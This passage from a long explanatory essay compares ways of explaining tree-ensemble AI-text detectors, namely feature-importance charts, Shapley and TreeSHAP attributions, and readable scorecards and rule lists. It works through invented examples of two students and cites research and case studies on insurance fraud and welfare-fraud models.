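| no | no | yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 1/3 |

The twin does not flag Ben, but unlike the original, it flags texts that have even sentences and neither of the other two features.

Its bar chart is identical to the original's. When shuffling changes a text's spelling value, the score still moves by 1/3, but in the opposite direction, which doesn't affect the importance score. The other two features are unchanged, so their bars stay the same.

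Ben might look at the chart and conclude that his clean spelling counted against him. He would be right about the original detector, but in the twin his clean spelling keeps his essay from being flagged. Both detectors flag Ana's essay, but her spelling mistakes lower her score in the original and raise it in the twin. More data would not help either of them choose between these readings, because the chart is already exact. Its three positive numbers don't show whether a feature raises or lowers a score, or whether any one essay is flagged.

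### The order depends on the measure

Those bars show how far the score moves. Counting how often the flag changes would be just as reasonable, since the flag, not the score, gets a student into trouble.

Shuffling gives a text a different value half the time. A different value for even sentences changes the original detector's flag for three of the four combinations of vocabulary and spelling, so the importance of even sentences is 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. A different value for spelling changes the flag only if the sentences are even and the vocabulary is unusual, which is true of a quarter of all texts, so the importance of spelling is 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125. Vocabulary has the same importance, because a different value for it changes the flag only if the sentences are even and there are spelling mistakes, which is also true of a quarter of texts.

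| Feature | Average change in score | Share of flags changed |
|---|---|---|
| Even sentence length | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| No spelling mistakes | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Common vocabulary | 0.083 | 0.125 |

Spelling is twice as important as vocabulary by the first measure and equally important by the second. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things, and a chart labelled "feature importance" may not make clear which measure its developers used.

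The same thing happens with real detectors. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, shuffling the features that measure vocabulary variety lowered a detector's average F1 by 0.035 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Removing those features and retraining the forest lowered it by only 0.012, presumably because other features carry some of the same information.

### Many values and shared information

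Some importance scores are also biased, so they misstate even what they are supposed to measure. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* that scores often overrate continuous features, which can take many values. They cite a 2007 paper by Strobl and colleagues on bias in forests' importance scores.

Impurity importance favors features with many values because they get more chances to look useful. Suppose a tree has reached a group of four texts, two by machines and two by people. A random yes/no feature separates them perfectly one time in eight. A random feature with a different number for every text puts them in a random order, which the tree can split at any point. Two of the six possible orders of the labels put both machine texts before or after both human texts, so this feature separates the group perfectly one time in three.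 Impurity importance gives full credit for such lucky splits, and a forest contains many small groups. Average sentence length therefore has an advantage over "contains a spelling mistake" even if neither feature is informative. Permutation importance suffers less from this bias if developers calculate it on texts that were not used to train the trees, because lucky splits don't help to classify those texts.

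Correlated features cause a different problem. Ayad and colleagues invented data in which one feature completely decided the outcome and a second did nothing. They trained forests on 1,000 cases at a time and varied how closely the second feature followed the first:

| Correlation | Importance of the deciding feature | Importance of the other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
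| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The forest predicted every outcome correctly in all four rows. A single tree gave the deciding feature all the credit every time. The forest probably spread the credit between the two features because its random choice of features left out the deciding one at some splits, so the tree had to use the other. In the last row, the features carry the same information, so nothing could tell them apart. But at a correlation of 0.9, a reader would wrongly think that a feature with no effect was a substantial part of the decision.

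In another run they flipped outcomes at random half the time, which left nothing to learn. The forest was right in 48 percent of cases, no better than a coin toss, yet the two features still scored 0.55 and 0.45. These scores always add up to 1, so even a forest that has learned nothing produces a ranking. All these results come from invented data with only two features, and the effects could be larger or smaller in a detector with 60.

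Permutation importance can make correlated features look unimportant. If a detector measures sentence length in both words and letters, shuffling one measurement leaves the other intact. The error therefore hardly rises, and both bars are short even if the detector relies on sentence length more than anything else. Likewise, the auditor looking for a forbidden signal might see a short bar for "first language" because the student's nationality and previous school carry the same information. The auditor would then approve a detector that treats foreign students differently.

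### Signs, curves and groups

Defenders of global explanations know about these problems and have remedies for several of them. Developers can shuffle related features together, so that one cannot stand in for another. They can also add a plus or minus sign to each bar, or draw a partial dependence curve, which shows the average score when every text receives the same value of one feature and keeps its own values of the others.

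Grouping features handles the hidden sentence length well, and the auditor could use it to test first language, nationality and school together. But it doesn't make the groups easier to understand. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, shuffling a group of probabilities from a neural network caused by far the largest drop in F1, 0.299. A reader learns from this that the forest depends mainly on another model, which nobody can read through.

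Showing the sign of a feature's effect can correct a reader's wrong guess about its direction. In the same study, greater variety of vocabulary by one measure pointed towards a machine author, though many readers would have expected the reverse. The vocabulary features played a different part when the task was to work out which chatbot had written a text. A sign therefore applies only to one model doing one task, and developers need to work it out again whenever either changes.

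Partial dependence curves distinguish the twins. With the original detector, the average score rises from 0.25 for texts with spelling mistakes to 0.58 for texts without them. With the twin, it falls by the same amount. The curves improve on the bars because Ben could see from them that clean spelling raises scores in one detector and lowers them in the other.

The curves are still averages, however. Take a third detector with the same threshold. Its first tree votes "machine" if a text has even sentences, common vocabulary or both. Its other two trees are identical, and each votes "machine" if a text has even sentences and no spelling mistakes. For texts with common vocabulary, this detector gives scores of 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, while the original gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Both average 0.5. The other averages match too, so all three curves are the same as the original's:

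| Feature | Average score if no | Average score if yes |
|---|---|---|
| Even sentence length | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Common vocabulary | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| No spelling mistakes | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The bars are also the same, but the third detector flags only texts with both even sentences and clean spelling. Ben's essay gets all three votes, while Ana's gets only one, so the detector clears it. Ana could have the correct bars, signs and curves and still not know whether the detector that produced them would flag her essay.

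Separate curves for texts with and without spelling mistakes would reveal the difference, because they would show how the features combine. This is easy with three features, but 60 features form 1,770 pairs, even without counting combinations of three, and the summary starts to become as hard to read as the forest.

A defender could answer that Ana doesn't need to know. Most drivers don't understand how a breathalyser works and rely on the people who certify it. That is a reasonable argument about choosing a detector, and a good reason to give auditors the best global summaries available. But in many places a driver who fails a breath test can have a blood test. Ana can't ask for a second measurement, so she will have to argue about her own essay.

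## Second view: explain each decision by scoring its features

Ana would have something specific to dispute if the developers told her how each feature of her essay had moved its score. Such a number is called a feature attribution. It describes one feature in one case, and its sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the score. Supporters of the second view agree that the bar chart didn't explain enough, but they think that giving each flag its own attributions would.

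Lenders have a reason to want attributions, because American rules can require them to give rejected applicants "reason codes", the main reasons for the refusal. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) recommended attributions as a source of these codes. Hall, who worked for H2O.ai, a company that sells machine-learning software, trained boosted trees on public credit card records to predict defaults. He then examined a customer whose predicted risk was higher than that of about 90 percent of the others. The attributions gave three likely reasons for declining further credit: the latest payment was two months late, the fourth most recent was also two months late, and the third most recent was zero. The customer could check all three against old statements.

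### Sharing out a score

The best-known attributions are Shapley values. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players according to what each contributed. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between one case's score and the average score.

Someone who knows nothing about an essay can only guess that the small detector will give it the average score, 0.417. Learning that Ana's sentences are even raises the expected score to 0.667. Learning that her vocabulary is common raises it to 0.833, and learning about her spelling mistakes lowers it to 0.667, her actual score. When the features are added in this order, sentences get +0.25, vocabulary +0.167 and spelling −0.167.

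The credit depends on the order, though. If vocabulary comes before sentences, it adds only 0.083, and the sentences then add 0.333. Tree 2 needs both features before it votes "machine", so whichever comes second gets more of the credit. The Shapley value averages over all the orders. Sentences come before vocabulary in half of them, so their Shapley value is halfway between 0.25 and 0.333, or 0.292. In general, the Shapley value of feature i is

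$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[f_x(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-f_x(P_i^R)\right]$$

Here M is the number of features, R runs through all M! orders of the features, and P with its indices is the set of features that come before feature i in order R. The function f_x gives the expected score when only the features in brackets are known.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Even sentence length | +0.292 (even) | +0.208 (even) |
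| Common vocabulary | +0.125 (common) | −0.125 (unusual) |
| No spelling mistakes | −0.167 (has mistakes) | +0.167 (has none) |
| Score | **0.667** | **0.667** |

The global chart hid that Ana and Ben have the same score for different reasons. Ana's vocabulary counted against her and her spelling mistakes helped her, whereas Ben's vocabulary helped him and his spelling counted against him. Attributions also distinguish the three detectors that had identical bars. In the twin, Ana's spelling mistakes count against her, at +0.167. In the third detector, which clears her, her attributions are +0.125 for sentences, +0.042 for vocabulary and −0.25 for spelling.

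The features' attributions always add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), which presents the standard method for tree ensembles, relies heavily on this property and two others. A feature that never changes the expected score gets an attribution of zero. And if developers change a model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are known, its attribution cannot fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties.

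An older method follows the case down each tree and credits every change in the expected score to the feature tested at that point. If tree 2 tests sentences first, Ana's expected result from that tree rises from 0.25 to 0.5, then to 1 when the tree tests vocabulary, so vocabulary gets twice as much credit as sentences. The tree's rule requires both features, and Shapley values credit them equally.

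However, the average is an odd starting point. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that there may be no case with the average score. Three votes can only produce a score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no essay can score 0.417. The attributions explain why Ana's essay scored 0.667 instead of 0.417, but she wants to know why the detector flagged it instead of clearing it.

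### Following all the paths at once

Twenty-two features have more than a sextillion orders. Many orders reveal the same features before the one in question, so a program can group them, but that still leaves about four million subsets to try. Lundberg and colleagues found a shortcut for trees, called TreeSHAP. (SHAP stands for Shapley additive explanations.)

TreeSHAP first estimates the score when only some features are known. The program sends the case down a tree, taking the usual branch whenever a test uses a known feature. If the feature is unknown, the program follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. The expected score is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

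Repeating this for every subset would take far too long. TreeSHAP walks through the tree once, tracking what share of the subsets of each size would reach each point. At a leaf, it uses those shares to calculate how much the leaf adds to each feature's attribution. The time per tree grows with the number of leaves times the square of the tree's depth. With 22 features and trees six levels deep, this reduces a factor of about 92 million to 36.

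The program can then add up the results from all the trees, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. This makes TreeSHAP's problem easier than Bassan and colleagues' questions, which is part of why TreeSHAP is fast. Nobody can answer their questions one tree at a time, because whether certain features would determine an ensemble's decision depends on all the votes together.

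### What to assume about an unknown feature

"The expected score when only some features are known" can mean two things. The conditional treatment averages over cases that share the known features. The interventional treatment keeps the known features fixed and fills in the others from the whole dataset, even if the resulting combination is unusual.

A hypothetical detector checks only whether a text's sentences are similar in length, and scores the text 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't. In its data, half the students write such sentences, and they are exactly the students who learned English as a second language. A flagged student scores 1 and the average is 0.5, so the features must account for a difference of 0.5. The interventional treatment assigns all of it to sentence length, because changing the student's first language alone would not change the score. A strictly conditional treatment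 assigns 0.25 each to sentence length and first language, because knowing either one is enough to know the other.

The student might want the interventional answer, which shows what the detector uses. An auditor looking for discrimination might prefer the conditional one, because it shows that the sentences are a stand-in for first language. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argued that neither treatment is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. Researchers have not settled on one since. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this choice is often the most consequential in the method, and cites one group that recommends the interventional treatment for almost every use and another that prefers the conditional one for managing risk.

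TreeSHAP has two versions, both in common use according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026). One treats features as independent. The other, which is the default, weights the branches as described above. This approximates the conditional treatment but can give wrong results. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes these errors to a hidden assumption that the feature tested at a split is independent of the others.

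A single tree might give a score of 1 to texts with both even sentences and common vocabulary, and 0 to all others. Of its 100 training texts, 40 have both features, 40 have neither, 10 have only even sentences and 10 have only common vocabulary. If the tree tests sentences first, the default version gives Ana +0.45 for sentences and +0.15 for vocabulary. If it tests vocabulary first, the two numbers swap, even though every text still gets the same score. An exact calculation would give +0.30 to each feature under either treatment.

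*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes a similar pair of trees, and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) reports a pair in which the same feature's attribution is positive in one tree and negative in the other. Some of this may cancel out over hundreds of trees, and developers can avoid it by using the interventional version. But a student who receives the numbers probably won't know which version produced them.

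### A detector that gives reasons

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *NOTAI.AI*, describe a public website that applies the second view. A visitor pastes in up to 512 words, and the program measures 22 features. Fifteen describe style and readability, such as average word length, the share of commas and the use of clichés. Six compare how predictable the sentences are to a language model with the predictability expected under that model. The last is the score of a separate neural network trained to detect machine-written text.

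Boosted trees combine the 22 features into a probability that a machine wrote the text. The developers used 40,000 English texts, a third by people, a third by machines, and a third by machines but altered to fool detectors. On the texts they held back for testing, the detector had an F1 of 0.97 and wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human texts.

The site then uses TreeSHAP to list the strongest evidence on each side, with the measured values. The attributions add up in log-odds, not percentage points, so an attribution of 1 can raise a probability from 27 to 50 percent or from 77 to 90 percent.

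Visitors can also ask for a short explanation in ordinary language. A language model (Google's Gemma 4) writes it from the label, the probability, the measured values and the strongest attributions. The developers' instructions restrict what it may claim:

- It may not present the evidence as proof that a person or a machine wrote the text.
- It may not call a feature value human-like or machine-like in general, outside this one prediction.
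- It may not add thresholds, measured values, causal explanations, or claims about confidence or the text's origin that are missing from its input.

It also has to state that the label reflects the detector's combined evidence and does not establish who wrote the text. It has to follow a feature's attribution when the feature's typical range points the other way.

Two other language models assessed whether 500 of these explanations were faithful to the detector's evidence. One rated 98.6 percent of them faithful, and the other rated 94.5 percent faithful among the 454 for which it gave a usable answer. The two models agreed 93.8 percent of the time, but they would have agreed nearly as often by chance because both rated almost all the explanations faithful. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues concede that language models do not replace human judges, and they have not yet tested whether the site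 improves people's judgement.

One panel lets visitors subtract chosen attributions and see the probability that remains. The developers also warn beside it that this is not what the model would predict for a changed text. In the small detector, for example, subtracting Ana's +0.125 for vocabulary leaves 0.542, but if she rewrote the essay with unusual vocabulary and changed nothing else, she would lose tree 2's vote and score 0.333.

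The site gives a flagged student much more information than a global ranking would, but the student may not be able to check that information. The features with the largest attributions on average were the sentences' mean predictability and the neural network's score. A student can count commas but cannot verify either of these. The neural network also gave 27.6 percent of the human texts a score of at least 0.5, and its score comes with no explanation.

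### When methods disagree about one case

LIME, a popular alternative to TreeSHAP, makes thousands of altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. Copies more like the original count more in the fit. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners resolve these disagreements with ad hoc rules.

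*XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP, LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling) sometimes disagree even on whether a feature raises or lowers the output. It recommends that analysts investigate such disagreements before acting. This is good advice for analysts, but a flagged student will probably see only one explanation and not know that another method would have shown a feature pushing the output the other way.

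Defenders of TreeSHAP can answer that some methods are better than others, even though they disagree. Hall created data in which four features mattered and eight were noise, and trained boosted trees on it. For one high-scoring case, LIME gave its largest attribution to a noise feature, while TreeSHAP gave that feature very little. LIME's weighted sum also matched the trees' predictions poorly around that case. But for a case with a middling score, TreeSHAP gave the same noise feature more weight than one of the four that mattered. Hall suspected that the trees were relying on noise there, which would mean that TreeSHAP was accurately describing a bad model.

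Changing the model can also change the reasons given for a decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used one method, SHAP, to compare models whose predictions agreed. Their attributions still differed, which the study attributes to the type of model. A university that replaced its forest with another kind of detector might therefore flag the same students for different reasons. Both explanations could be correct, because two models can reach the same score in different ways.

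### Features that carry the same information

Correlated features muddle attributions as well as global rankings. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of one feature changes the credit given to the others. In tree 2, Ana's sentences and vocabulary each get 0.375 of that tree's vote. Suppose the developers add a second measure of vocabulary that always agrees with the first. Under the conditional treatment, the sentences now get 0.417 and each vocabulary measure gets 0.167. The two vocabulary measures together get less than the single one did, although neither the essay nor its score has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different results, depending on whether the auditors included a near-duplicate of a sensitive feature.

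The interventional treatment has a different problem, because it can combine values that never occur together. NotAI.AI measures the number of words, the number of sentences and the average sentence length. Filling these in separately could produce an essay of 400 words in 20 sentences with an average of 35 words per sentence, when the true average would be 20. The training data contains no such essay, but the model's score for it would affect the attributions. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

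Grouping related features can help, as it does with global rankings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for attributions to groups. Ana would also find a single score for "vocabulary" easier to understand than separate scores for two nearly identical measures. But somebody has to choose the groups, and features often overlap too much for one choice to be obvious.

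### What an attribution leaves open

Two detectors measure only average sentence length, in five equally common bands:

| Sentences | Very short | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Detector B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A student with medium sentences scores 0.6 in both detectors, so the attribution is +0.2 in both. Longer sentences would raise the student's score in detector A and lower it in detector B, but the student can't tell from the attribution which detector produced the score.

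In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result about every method whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the average score, and that treats a feature on its own whenever the model does. These methods include Shapley values. For any two ways a model might respond to a small change in a feature, such as rising and falling, a flexible enough class of models contains some of each kind with exactly the same attribution. Someone who knows only the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to tell the two kinds apart any better than by tossing a coin.

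They also tested this on neural networks trained on five tables of data and three collections of images. They checked whether attributions could show which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether they could show if the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables. LIME did worse than SHAP in Hall's test, so which method is better can depend on the question.

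Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover tree ensembles directly. The theorem assumes that the class includes models whose output can change gradually, whereas a tree's output changes in steps. But a single tree could compute either of the two detectors in the table, so the same problem can arise with trees. NotAI.AI has features of this kind. Its developers found that an average word length below about 3.87 letters or above about 4.89 tends to count as evidence of a machine, and anything in between as evidence of a human. A student who learns only that word length counted against her does not know whether her words were too short or too long. The site also shows the measured value, but that helps only if she knows the limits.

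Developers can avoid this problem by constraining the model. In Hall's credit model, the prediction could only move in one direction as each feature rose, so the direction of a later payment's effect was known in advance. This constraint makes sense for debts, but few features of an essay have an obvious direction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered cases to find out. Counterfactual explanations are based on the same idea.

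Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. One of their examples can be read as a small essay detector. It first tests whether the sentences are even in length. If they are, it flags the essay only if the vocabulary is common. If they aren't, it flags the essay only if there are no spelling mistakes.

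Ben's sentences are even and his vocabulary is unusual, so the detector clears him without testing his spelling. His clean spelling still gets a Shapley value of +0.125. He could reasonably conclude that careful spelling had counted against him, even though the detector did not use it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can even outrank relevant ones in yes/no classifiers with any number of features.

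Something similar happens to Ana in the original detector. Her even sentences and common vocabulary are enough for a flag whatever her spelling, yet spelling has an attribution larger in size (−0.167) than vocabulary (+0.125). This is partly because these numbers explain the score rather than the flag. In Shapley values for the flag itself, counted as 1 or 0, vocabulary gets +0.292 and spelling gets −0.083, which is much smaller but still not zero.

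The Shapley value is mathematically defensible, and a defender could say that Ben has misread it. It averages how much learning a fact changes the expected result, including cases where other facts are still unknown. Before anyone knows about his sentences, for example, learning that his spelling is clean raises the expected result from 0.5 to 0.75. But Ben already knows all three facts about his essay. Huang and Marques-Silva propose another score that gives irrelevant features zero, but it requires listing every minimal set of features that would settle the decision, which is difficult for complex models.

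### Fraud experts at an insurance company

In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) tried several kinds of local explanation at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. The company wanted to find fraud among sick leave policies and had about 40,000 records, of which only 129 were labelled fraudulent. Its detector combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and used 49 features. Fraud experts saw only a score for each case they received and had to investigate from there.

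The researchers built two dashboards and used three techniques. The first was an attribution method that credits each change along a tree's path to the feature tested there, much like the older method that Lundberg and colleagues criticised. The second varied one feature at a time and plotted the score. The third extracted from the trees short rules that applied to the case. On the company's data, each technique ranked different features as most important.

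The disagreement is understandable because the techniques measure different things. The score barely moved when one feature changed alone, since the detector relied on several features together. The reaction worried Collaris and colleagues. They showed the results to five fraud experts, who were very positive. Neither the fraud team nor the company's data scientists let the disagreement affect their assessment. They readily trusted the explanations and did not question them "even when provoked". The fraud experts also mistook correlations that the model had found for causes.

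The study included only five experts at one company and did not measure whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. It also predates the widespread use of TreeSHAP, and a better method might have produced better explanations. But a better method would not have made the experts more likely to notice a bad explanation. If professional fraud investigators did not question explanations that pointed to different features, a flagged student who sees only one list of numbers is unlikely to question it.

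The experts preferred the dashboard with the rules, finding it clear and concise. Researchers are still working on rule-based explanations. In *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) choose a few trees that voted with the majority, favouring accurate trees with short paths. They then merge the tests that the case passed into a list of conditions such as "salary above 20,000". Each condition is a real test from the forest, but the full list is not a path through any of its trees. The researchers also warn that explanations can help an attacker work out whose records were in the training data.

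## Third view: use a model that people can read directly

Supporters of the third view would replace the ensemble with a model that people can read directly, instead of explaining the ensemble. People then wouldn't need a separate explanation, or have to wonder which of several explanations to believe. Rudin, the best-known defender of this view, argued for it in 2018.

An explanation of a black box can't match it in every case. If it did, developers could use the explanation to make decisions and wouldn't need the black box. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the people who receive it can't tell whether it is wrong about them. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it misdescribes the decision for one person in ten. An error rate that hardly matters for film recommendations is serious for parole decisions. On tables of meaningful features, simple models usually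 predict about as well as forests and boosted trees, so the black box often brings no benefit. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Larger gains came from reading a model's results to find and fix mistakes in the data. If all this is right, anyone who wants to use an ensemble for a high-stakes decision should first have to show that no readable model would do.

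The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong if taken literally. Rudin is thinking of a second model that imitates the first, but an attribution doesn't imitate anything. Ana's +0.292 for even sentences is an exact Shapley value, and trees 1 and 2 did vote "machine" on her essay. Accounts like these fail by leaving things out, which Rudin also criticizes. She shows heatmaps for an image classifier in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

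An imitation can also predict a model's outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal record. If so, the journalists' model could predict the scores well and still give a defendant a false reason for his score.

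### A scorecard for Ana and Ben

For the small essay detector, Rudin's advice is easy to follow. This scorecard flags an essay at three points or more:

| | Points | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sentence length | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Common vocabulary | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No spelling mistakes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | **3** | **3** |

The scorecard makes the same decision as the three trees for all eight kinds of text. An essay without even sentences can reach only two points, which is too few to be flagged, and an essay with even sentences needs one more point to be flagged. The scorecard's scores can differ from the forest's, but only the flag has consequences for the writer. For example, a text with common vocabulary and nothing else gets one point from the scorecard and zero from the forest.

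Ana can now check her result by hand. She can see that her spelling did not affect it, and that she would have to dispute either her sentences or her vocabulary. Scorecards also distinguish the three detectors that had identical bar charts. The twin's scorecard gives its last point for spelling mistakes instead of for clean spelling. The scorecard for the detector that clears Ana needs only two entries, one point each for even sentences and clean spelling, with a flag at two points.

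A teacher can also adjust the scorecard's result for facts it leaves out. Rudin argues that people often need to combine a risk score with facts that weren't given to the model, which is hard if they don't know what is already in the score. COMPAS, for instance, ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. Suppose Ben's teacher knows that the whole class used a spelling checker. She can cross out his point for clean spelling, which leaves him with two points and clears him. If she had only a score from a forest of 500 trees, she would have to guess how much to subtract.

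The example favors Rudin's view because the forest is tiny and happens to have an exact scorecard. Not every small detector has one. The detector in Huang and Marques-Silva's paper flags essays with even sentences if their vocabulary is common, and all other essays if their spelling is clean. No scorecard can match it exactly, because a scorecard gives even sentences a fixed number of points. Those points would have to raise the score of an essay with common vocabulary and spelling mistakes, but lower the score of one with unusual vocabulary and clean spelling.

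Publishing the scorecard would also help cheats. A student with a chatbot would only have to vary the length of the sentences, since the other items can't add up to three points. The forest has the same weakness, but fewer people would know about it. The problem is more serious for essays than for Rudin's examples, because a defendant can't edit his age or criminal record.

### Lists, curves and extracted rules

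A rule list can express what a scorecard can't. It is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. Huang and Marques-Silva's detector takes four lines:

1. If the sentences are even and the vocabulary is common, flag the essay.
2. Otherwise, if the sentences are even, clear it.
3. Otherwise, if there are no spelling mistakes, flag it.
4. Otherwise, clear it.

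Programs can learn such lists from data. Rudin gives an example from CORELS, a program that searches possible rules and can certify that it has found the best list by its own measure. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks got each item wrong 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of the forms would contain at least one mistake. Rudin adds that there is no obvious way to make money from a list of three rules.

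A reader can see that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and can object if that seems unfair.

An explainable boosting machine works more like a scorecard, except that the points for a feature can vary smoothly with its value. The model adds up one curve for each feature:

$$\text{score}(x)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

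Here β₀ is a starting value, and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first feature's curve at this case's value. In a detector, the sum is usually in log-odds, which the program converts to a probability. The program learns the curves by boosting, but lets each small tree test only one feature. It cycles through the features repeatedly, and each new tree slightly corrects the remaining errors. The program then adds up all the trees that test sentence length to get the curve for that feature. The resulting model is a tree ensemble, sometimes with thousands of trees, but it can be shown as one graph per feature because no tree mixes features. Developers can also include some pairs of features, each of which needs a two-dimensional chart.

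These curves are the whole model, whereas partial dependence curves, which look similar, average what a more complicated model does. A student with sentences of medium length could see whether longer ones would raise or lower her score, which the attribution of +0.2 didn't show. Each curve adds the same amount whatever the other features are, so the order in which features become known makes no difference, and under the interventional treatment a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve minus the curve's average.

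Researchers can also use a readable model to check explanation methods, because the model's reasons are known. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, trained models to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would die in the hospital. For one patient, they compared the words that mattered most in a logistic regression with the words that SHAP and LIME picked out. SHAP's list was almost the same as the regression's, while LIME's shared only two words with the regression's.

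Developers can also train an ensemble first and then extract a readable model from it. Every path from the top of a tree to a point further down is a rule, and Liu and colleagues use an optimisation program to select a few of these rules from the ensemble. The program can drop a rule's later conditions, and it gives each selected rule a new weight. It looks for the set of rules that predicts best within a limit, such as ten rules. The resulting model predicts a new case by adding up the contributions of the rules that fit it. Older methods such as RuleFit (2008) could select rules but not shorten them, so rules from deep in a tree stayed long. *Explaining Random Forest and XGBoost with Shallow Decision Trees* (Pensa, Crombach and colleagues, 2025) uses small trees instead of rules.

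The ten extracted rules show a student how the detector works only if the university uses them in place of the ensemble to flag essays. If it keeps flagging essays with the ensemble and just hands out the rules, they are the kind of explanation Rudin warns about, and they will be wrong for some students.

### What readability costs

The household-income survey gives an idea of the price:

| Model | Size | Variation in income explained |
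|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 4 rules | 28% |
| Rules extracted from the ensemble | 10 rules | 50% |
| Boosted ensemble | up to 32,000 rules | 55% |

Someone who followed the third view by using a small tree would lose about half of the ensemble's explanatory power. The ten rules recover about four-fifths of that loss. In another example, using wind data, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and barely improved after that. So a readable model can come close to the ensemble, but in the income survey it was still 5 points short, and producing it required training the ensemble first. Rudin could answer that her claim is about data that someone has already turned into meaningful features, whereas the survey had about 15,000 possible inputs for 4,000 people.

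Raw text is harder for some readable models. In Naylor and colleagues' tests, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.765, compared with 0.793 for a random forest and 0.836 for a large neural network. A set of 50 simple rules reached 0.735. The search for the best possible small tree reached its one-hour limit and returned one that was barely better than chance (0.51), and CORELS could not handle data of that size. Hardware and software may have improved in the five years since then. But logistic regression, the oldest and simplest method in the comparison, beat the forest with 0.811. It has a separate weight for each word or phrase, so a clinician can look up any one of them, although there are too many to read comfortably.

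Detectors that use a few dozen measurements of style instead of raw words are closer to what Rudin has in mind. In Pudasaini and colleagues' tests on the PAN CLEF collection, logistic regression had an F1 of 95.5, and the forest had 95.8. A university would struggle to justify rejecting the logistic regression over 0.3 points. The gap may be much larger in other cases, and the only way to find out is to train both models on the same data.

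### Two cities look for welfare fraud

Rotterdam and Amsterdam built models to decide whose welfare payments or applications to investigate. Rotterdam used boosted trees, and Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine.

Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyzed it in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The model had 315 inputs and 500 trees of up to nine questions each. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score and investigated about the top 1,000 on average. Some investigations included home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than picking people at random.

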